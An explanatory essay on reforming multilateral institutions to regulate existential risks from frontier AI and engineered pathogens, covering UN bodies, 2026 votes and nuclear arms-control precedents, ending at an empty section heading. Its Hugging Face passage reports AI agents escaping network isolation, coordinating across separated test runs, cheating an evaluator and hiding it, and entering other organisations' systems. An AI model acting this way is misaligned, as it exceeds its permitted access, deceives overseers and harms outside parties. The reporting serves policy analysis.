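# Reforming multilateral institutions to act on existential technology risks

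## The international bodies and the reform proposed in September 2026

Multilateral institutions are bodies that states set up by agreement to deal with matters that none of them can settle alone. The best known is the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. Others include the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States mostly set these bodies' mandates, meaning their formal tasks and powers, in the decades after 1945, long before anyone had to regulate software that acts on its own. Governments now disagree over whether these bodies, or a new one, should make and enforce rules for technologies that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Proposals range from small procedural changes to a new agency with inspectors.

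An existential technology risk is a danger from a technology that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the broader idea of existential risk in academic terms in 2002. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if societies recovered, but an outcome in which everybody survived could, if people permanently lost the power to decide what happens to them.

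The main worry about advanced AI is loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, uses the term for cases where people can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, already carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. The fear is mostly about its successors, above all superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. Nobody has measured the probability of this, and the Panel gives no figure. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade above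 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that people have altered, for instance to spread more easily or to evade existing immunity. A state weapons programme, a small group or a laboratory accident could release one. Biologists disagree over whether any pathogen could kill everyone, but a collapse from which societies never recovered would also count as an existential catastrophe. The risks from pathogens and AI overlap, because a capable AI model can supply expertise that an attacker lacks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France made this argument when the Security Council met on frontier AI on 23 September 2026.

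A country can achieve a good deal by regulating its own laboratories for both technologies. But carriers can take a contagious pathogen across borders whatever the rules were where it started, so every country depends on the weakest laboratory oversight anywhere. AI crosses borders even more easily. A developer in one country may run a system on servers in another for users everywhere, under different rules in each, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Once others have copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them. Competition also discourages national regulation, because a government that restricts its own developers immediately puts them at a competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefit depends on rivals doing the same.

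The United States and China are home to most frontier AI developers, so two well-enforced national laws would cover most of the danger from AI for now. How long that stays true depends on how quickly developers elsewhere catch up. These laws would not address the danger from pathogens.

### What each body can decide

The UN Charter gives the Security Council the strongest legal powers of any international body. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, so each of the five can veto it. Abstaining does not block it. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, including those with no seat on it. Once it has found a threat to international peace, it may order sanctions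 or authorise force. It can also impose general duties, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, need a qualified majority of two thirds of those voting. The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN itself, such as setting its budget, making appointments and creating new bodies, but it can only make recommendations to states.

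On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the full Assembly will consider it in December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). If the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not bind the 57 states that voted against it.

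Many treaties provide for a regular meeting of the states that have joined, usually called a conference of the parties or a review conference. The meeting has only the powers the treaty gives it, and it binds only those states. Often it decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member formally objects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the nearest thing to a global rule on engineered pathogens, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its parties meet in review conferences, decide by consensus in practice, and have never given the treaty an inspectorate.

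A specialised agency is an organisation with its own founding treaty, members and budget that is linked to the UN by an agreement. Examples include the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which writes technical standards for communications. Much of what these agencies issue is advice or voluntary standards, but some can make binding rules. The World Health Organization's assembly may adopt regulations on the international spread of disease, which bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. Members therefore do not have to ratify each new set of regulations.

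The IAEA often appears in the same list, though strictly it is a separate organisation that reports to both the Assembly and the Security Council. It is best known for its safeguards, which use declarations, accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards bind a state through an agreement that the state concludes with the agency.

New duties for states usually require a new treaty. Negotiations often begin with an Assembly resolution, and negotiators then adopt a text by consensus or by a vote. Governments sign the treaty to show that they intend to join, which obliges them not to undermine it in the meantime. They then ratify it under their own law; in the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, once a condition in its text is met, usually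 a set number of ratifications, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

These steps took years for the Biological Weapons Convention. A disarmament committee in Geneva negotiated the text, the Assembly commended it in December 1971, and states began signing it in April 1972. It entered into force in March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it. The text required that these include the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

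### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies that deal specifically with AI, but neither can make rules. Both originated in a 39-member advisory group that the UN created in 2023, one of Secretary-General António Guterres's earlier efforts (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the group's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, helped bring about both bodies. The General Assembly established them by consensus in a single resolution in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

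One of these bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It initially had consensus support, but when the General Assembly appointed its 40 members, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and its sister body a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States lost by 117 votes to 2, joined only by Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. In the Security Council, a US veto would have blocked the proposal.

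The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and shorter thematic briefs when new issues arise. Their findings don't need UN approval, whereas governments go through the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Panel describes its mandate as scientific and non-political. It documents where scientists agree and disagree, but it may not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. It works from existing research and has no right to enter laboratories or demand companies' data.

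The Panel's July 2026 report found no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need solid evidence to regulate well but face a technology that changes faster than the evidence comes in.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, on subjects from open-source software to safe and trustworthy AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people took part, including representatives of 170 countries, and that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. At the meeting, the Assembly's president,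 Annalena Baerbock, urged governments not to wait for all 193 members to agree before acting to protect children. Guterres warned that the line between civilian and military AI is artificial, since the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield.

The Dialogue meets again at UN headquarters in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The Assembly plans to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support for the May session, Biometric Update reports. Informal meetings of the Assembly make no formal decisions.

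### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. OpenAI had been training and testing these agents on cybersecurity problems since May. The Panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* outlines how the agents got round network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps. Legit.ng reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

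The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, was about the incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the Panel lists ordinary security failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, better security would only delay the problem, perhaps briefly, because more capable agents will be better at finding the gaps. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control and, in keeping with its mandate, makes no recommendations. Its most useful observation for anyone designing an institution is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

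Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected a proven remedy, corporate liability. They also find the Panel itself opaque. They have a point about the remedy, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States and American law could reach both companies involved in the breach. The breach alone is therefore weak evidence for a global body.

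A second case from the same months is better evidence. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A later government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. The system of a company under one government's law had accessed another government's computers without the company intending it. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models being tested got into other organisations' systems.

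### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By then AI had become a main subject at the UN. Of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate that September, 128 mentioned it, against five delegations four years earlier, the Center on International Cooperation notes. On 21 September, the day of the Panel's brief, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the margins of the Assembly. The text begins with AI's promise for science and the economy, then turns to recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The signatories make three demands:

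1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", one "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

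Verification is how states check that others keep an agreement. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability in an AI system at which agreed duties begin. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of several AI companies had asked for one days before.

The Finnish presidency, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other European signatories came from Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The remaining signatories were the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

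The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia did not sign either, so no country with a Security Council veto was among the initial signatories. The next day President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Meanwhile, the United States was seeking to set up a channel with China so that the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents.

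Support for the Call for Control has grown slightly. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission by 22 September, one country more than at the launch. Guterres welcomed the text, which remains open to others. France has also moved closer. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, cites the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation.

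Critics on the other side think the leaders' approach is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. The European Union and the United States could instead enforce their existing laws, he said, with prison for executives if necessary. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports his point about the time an agreement would take, but governments can prosecute under existing law while they negotiate.

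The institution in the third demand is the running example from here on. It is concrete enough to test a design against, and nearly everything about it is still open. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the IAEA has a founding treaty, a board and inspectors, and the Call specifies none of these. Even its readers differ on what the signatories asked for. cash.ch described a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks. The word "binding" does not appear in the demand, and to "enable" verification may mean no more than helping states to check one another. A designer would have to settle at least the following:

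- **Legal form.** The institution could rest on a new treaty, become a specialised agency, sit under the General Assembly, or amount to extra tasks for a body that already exists.
- **Standards.** They could be advice or law, and could apply to companies directly or only through their governments.
- **Access.** Someone has to say what inspectors may see, at whose request, and whether military systems count.
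- **Thresholds.** The signatories name no ability and no test, and do not say who would declare that a system had crossed the line.
- **Powers once states convene.** They might order a pause in development, or only talk. The Call contains no voting rule.
- **Membership.** It is unclear whether the institution could start work without the United States and China.
- **Violations and upkeep.** The Call is silent on penalties and on money. It also has no procedure for revising standards as AI changes.

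Singapore, one of the signatories, has since made a more definite proposal. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, a treaty that would set out general duties and leave the detail to later agreements. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification, two jobs that call for different institutions, and he named distrust between countries as the obstacle. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open negotiations, Biometric Update reported. A convention would still leave open whether one country would accept an evaluation done in another, and whether the international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

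## Finding out why a body is blocked

Balakrishnan blamed distrust between countries for the lack of global AI rules. Others blame the veto, the UN's budget or the pace of diplomacy. A reformer has to find out which explanation fits a particular body, because the remedies differ. Abolishing a veto won't help an agency that has no inspectors, and new inspectors can't do their work if no state has agreed to let them in.

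It helps to separate five causes. Each leaves a sign that an outsider can look for in meeting records, votes and budgets.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that lets one member block | Most members back a specific text, and it fails because one or a few object | Another voting rule, or another forum |
| A missing or disputed mandate | Members argue about whether the body may handle the subject at all | A new or clearer mandate |
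| Unwillingness among the states that matter | States that hold the technology reject the substance in every forum, even where a vote cannot bind them | Bargaining and reassurance, or rules among the willing |
| Lack of money, staff or access to companies' knowledge | The body has powers it doesn't use, or it relies on what companies choose to disclose | Funds, technical staff, a legal right to information |
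| Slow procedure | Members agree on the substance, but the text arrives after the technology has moved on | Deadlines, standing committees, quicker ways to update rules |

Slow procedure is the easiest of these to misdiagnose. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, fairly argues that many of the UN's ways of deliberating date from an era of telegrams. But members who dislike a text can also delay it on purpose, and from outside this looks the same as slow procedure. One check is whether the same governments have ever moved quickly. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal recalls that governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989, without years of haggling over the perfect institutional fit. If governments act quickly on one danger, procedure is probably not what holds them back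 on another.

Lack of capacity is easier to measure. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $527 billion in 2026. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years. The major laboratories spend more than that in a week, according to Chatham House. Most regulators can't test a frontier model independently and depend on developers' own reports. A new international body would start with the same limitations, while the UN is cutting spending.

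Several causes usually block a body at once, so a designer needs to know which one would still block it if the others went away. A useful test is whether the states that hold the technology would comply if members changed a rule tomorrow. If they would, the rule was the obstacle and reforming it is worth the political effort. Otherwise, those states can ignore the reform by not ratifying it.

Governments exaggerate their refusals while they negotiate, so their statements are weak evidence for the test. Better evidence comes from how a state votes when the result can't bind it, whether it objects to a word or to the whole idea, and whether it already does something similar at home or with one partner. The test works better for frontier AI, where two countries hold most of the technology, than for engineered pathogens. Many countries have laboratories that could create a dangerous pathogen,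 and a small state's refusal may matter as much as a large one's.

### The autonomous weapons conference

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Few people think they could end humanity, but the November 2026 conference that dealt with them is the most recent full attempt to start negotiating binding rules on military AI. The record of who objected to which words is also unusually detailed.

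The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's parties negotiate a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters.

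*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over five days in Geneva. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

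On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. The majority then fell back on a mix of binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning, the remaining proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

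Under this decision, a group of government experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also welcomed it as a significant step (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross saw a missed opportunity. Nothing rules out a treaty, but adopting a protocol in 2028 would again require consensus, so Washington and Moscow would have to change their minds within two years.

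Negotiations would have begun under a two-thirds rule, since about 100 of the 128 parties, or 78 per cent, supported them. But the test is whether the main opponents would have complied with the outcome, and they probably would not have. Russia objected to the substance of new limits. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told a Security Council debate on new technologies and maritime security that existing international law fully covers military AI and that he saw no convincing grounds for extra preventive limits, the Russian agency TASS reported.

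Parties to the convention choose which protocols to accept, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate a treaty and then stayed out. Instead they fought over single words, in Russia's case until the early hours of the morning. The most likely explanation is that they expected the treaty to hurt them even if they stayed out, perhaps by damaging their reputations or because allies and arms buyers would join it. If so, the consensus rule did real damage by preventing a treaty among willing states that even its opponents took seriously. A majority rule would have made that treaty possible without restraining the largest military powers. Supporters could still take another legal route and negotiate one outside the consensus forum.

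### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. On 23 September 2026, during its month as Council president, France held the first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

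Bengio argued that no country alone could contain the three threats he named: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that any one company can slow down, but it has no assurance that its rivals would do the same, and providing that assurance is the best reason for a rule.

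France argued that AI belonged on the Security Council's agenda because it puts expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks within reach of more people. A European diplomat made the same case to Reuters, giving the example of algorithms that interact and trigger a war (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN*). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

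Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected new global structures outright. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes his warning that dialogue "in this forum and in others cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep a technological monopoly and pressing other countries to use their products instead of China's. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". Much of this was about who gets access to AI rather than who may inspect it. Chatham House judges that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

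Many members said the Council should not encroach on other UN bodies that deal with AI, according to the IPS Journal article. Russia's deputy ambassador objected more pointedly, saying that each state should decide its own controls and that any international dialogue should rest on consensus. The Russian mission added that Western countries dominate the Council and would probably use it to impose their own interests, at the expense of specialised forums open to everyone, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

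These are the signs of a disputed mandate, but in the Security Council such a dispute is hard to distinguish from unwillingness to act, because the Charter lets the Council itself decide what threatens international peace. Nine votes and no veto would settle whether frontier AI falls within its remit, as they did for non-state groups and nuclear weapons in 2004. As a permanent member, Russia can veto any resolution that a Western majority might propose, so its complaint makes more sense as a worry about influence short of binding decisions, such as who sets the agenda and which experts get to speak.

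No one used a veto on 23 September, because France had called a briefing and there was nothing to vote on. The possibility of a veto may still have discouraged governments from drafting a resolution. Removing the veto would change little in this case, since Kratsios objected to global governance in any forum, and sanctions or force against the United States over its AI companies are unrealistic under any voting rule.

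### The vote on Russia's AI draft

The General Assembly's committees have no veto and don't require consensus, so the Second Committee's vote on Russia's draft AI resolution is a chance to see what happens without either. The vote took place on 24 November 2026, according to the Russian mission. The draft is described as supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It would affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI, and it leaves out military uses. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) adds that the draft opposes letting a small group of countries and corporations monopolise AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to TASS.

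The draft received 79 votes for and 57 against. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian accounts report 42. On either count, fewer than half of the states that took part supported the draft, but it passed because abstentions don't count towards the majority.

The 57 opponents objected for different reasons. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the draft, two months after it helped launch the Call for Control, which Canada, Australia and Ireland had also signed. Several of these governments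 therefore opposed the draft without opposing international AI rules.

Some supporters and abstainers had reservations that fit other rows of the table. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the next Dialogue.

The split was not inevitable, since the Assembly had created both bodies by consensus in August 2025. Denmark, then speaking for the European Union, said the agreement sent "a strong signal to the world" about the UN's relevance. Fifteen months later, members divided over a text presented as supporting the same two bodies.

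The Assembly already has the majority voting that critics of consensus want elsewhere. It let Russia, with North Korea among its co-sponsors, win approval for a text over the objections of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. China supported the text, so the vote did not simply divide states with frontier AI from those without it. But the United States can ignore the resolution if the Assembly adopts it, and now has a new example of the kind of majority it distrusts.

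### The American case for national regulation

The United States gives reasons for its refusal, and a reformer who can't answer them will not get far. The first is accountability. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Kratsios telling the Council that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and "You should do the same for your people". Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but they have no comparable way to remove the head of an international agency, who answers to 193 governments, many of them unelected.

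A lack of knowledge may also block a body. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise by sharing best practice. If countries regulate separately, they can try different rules and copy the ones that work. A mistaken global rule would apply everywhere, and changing it might require the agreement of states that benefit from it. These differences matter more when the evidence is thin, as the Scientific Panel says it is.

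A global regulator would also concentrate power. New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reports that Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control" at a summit in New Delhi in February. An agency that could license or halt the most powerful systems would decide who gets to have them. A few governments might capture it, or incumbent companies might use its licences to keep competitors out, so the people who most fear AI in the hands of a few should take this risk seriously.

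Finally, the United States could lose its lead. Trump told the Assembly that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. If frontier AI brings a decisive military and economic advantage, a country that obeys a limit while its rival cheats could fall behind permanently. Inspectors who see how a laboratory trains its models might also take its secrets back to their own countries. The United States has a commercial interest too, though that does not make the security argument wrong. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a July 2025 US executive order on AI exports aims for the worldwide adoption of American technology and standards.

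The main reply is that some of the risks spread beyond the country that regulates them. Australia could have followed Kratsios's advice fully and still had no say in how OpenAI contained the agent that entered Australia's health statistics portal. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of shared software. The harm so far has been modest, and strict American law could have prevented most of it. But Australians would then depend on a legislature they do not elect for their safety, so the argument from accountability also supports giving other countries some say.

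The argument about concentrated power also applies to leaving AI to a few developers. Bengio named this danger, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Someone will hold this power either way, and a designer can limit an agency's share with narrow tasks, courts and expiry dates. The fear of losing the lead is mostly a fear of accepting limits that rivals do not. It is a strong objection to rules that nobody can check, but a much weaker one to a mutual limit that both sides can verify. Whether inspectors can verify such a limit without exposing secrets is a technical question, and if they cannot, this part of the American case stands.

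The underlying disagreement is about how large the risk is. CSIS notes that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Someone who believes that will see a new agency only as a burden, while someone who thinks the chance of permanent disaster is even a few per cent will accept a good deal of bureaucracy to reduce it. Voting reform can't settle that disagreement, though better evidence might.

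### Whether procedure or interests cause the paralysis

Many campaigners blame procedure. After the Geneva conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that the consensus principle had produced "an empty agreement". Løvold said the final days showed how consensus turns broad support into a non-binding minimum. Chatham House agrees that consensus at the UN tends to produce the lowest common denominator, but it puts more weight on countries' interests. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting international rules. China won't open its laboratories. Many poorer countries would rather secure access to AI than restrict it, because they depend on American or Chinese technology.

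Evidence from the three meetings of autumn 2026 favours Chatham House's view. The Geneva meeting required consensus, the Security Council allowed a veto, and the Second Committee decided by simple majority. The United States opposed the main proposal or idea in all three. If the rules were the main problem, its position or the practical result should have been different in the Second Committee, where it couldn't block, but neither was. The comparison is rough because the subjects differed and some of the American objections in the committee were to that particular draft.

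However, states' interests can change faster than institutions do. The United States let the 2025 resolution on the Panel pass by consensus, then voted against the Panel's members about six months later under the same president. Chatham House expects that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. That is plausible, but waiting for a crisis is dangerous with existential risks, because the first real one might be one from which nobody recovers. Smaller incidents like those of 2026 may change governments' minds in time, but only for a while, and a body that then needs three years to agree its own procedure would waste the opportunity. Procedure therefore deserves attention before the main states are willing to act, even if it can't make them willing.

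Unwillingness also varies by task. In the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance, his government was discussing the AI incident channel with China. After meeting Trump on 24 September, Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Miliband described Britain's AI Security Institute as working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories.

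A designer should therefore apply the test separately to each task that the Call for Control proposes for its institution. The United States and China might well comply with a duty to report serious incidents, since they were already arranging to report them to each other. Common methods for testing models look possible for the United States and its allies, but uncertain for China. Inspections of how companies train their models fail the test in both countries for now, whatever the voting rule.

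## What nuclear arms control teaches a designer

The United States and the Soviet Union once refused to open their nuclear work to each other, much as the United States and China now refuse to open AI training. In 1946 the United States would not give up its bombs until a system of control was working inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. By July 1988 American inspectors were living next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors were living near one in Utah. Governments tried several designs for arms control between those dates, and the results are some of the best evidence on what rival states will accept.

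### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not work.

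Nuclear arms control was difficult because making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve much of the same work. If governments may run the plants and only promise not to build bombs, inspectors have to judge what a government intends. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and an agency that only policed would fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Each government would also have a reason to cheat, because it would suspect the others of cheating.

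The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept the safer uses under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation. The Authority would also do its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much as a potential cheat. It would spread its plants among countries so that, if the scheme collapsed, no government would gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil.

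All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that could keep a chain reaction going, so that controlling uranium meant controlling the bomb. The consultants said that protection would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The plan had a drawback for the United States, which would have to share its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The United States would disclose how to build the bomb itself last, and the committee set no date for it to stop making bombs.

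A modern equivalent would be an international laboratory with the sole right to train the most powerful AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists Emery-Xu and colleagues among the researchers who have revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies. As in 1946, the attraction is that inspectors would only have to find the forbidden activity, in this case a training run, and not work out its purpose.

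### Baruch's changes and the vote

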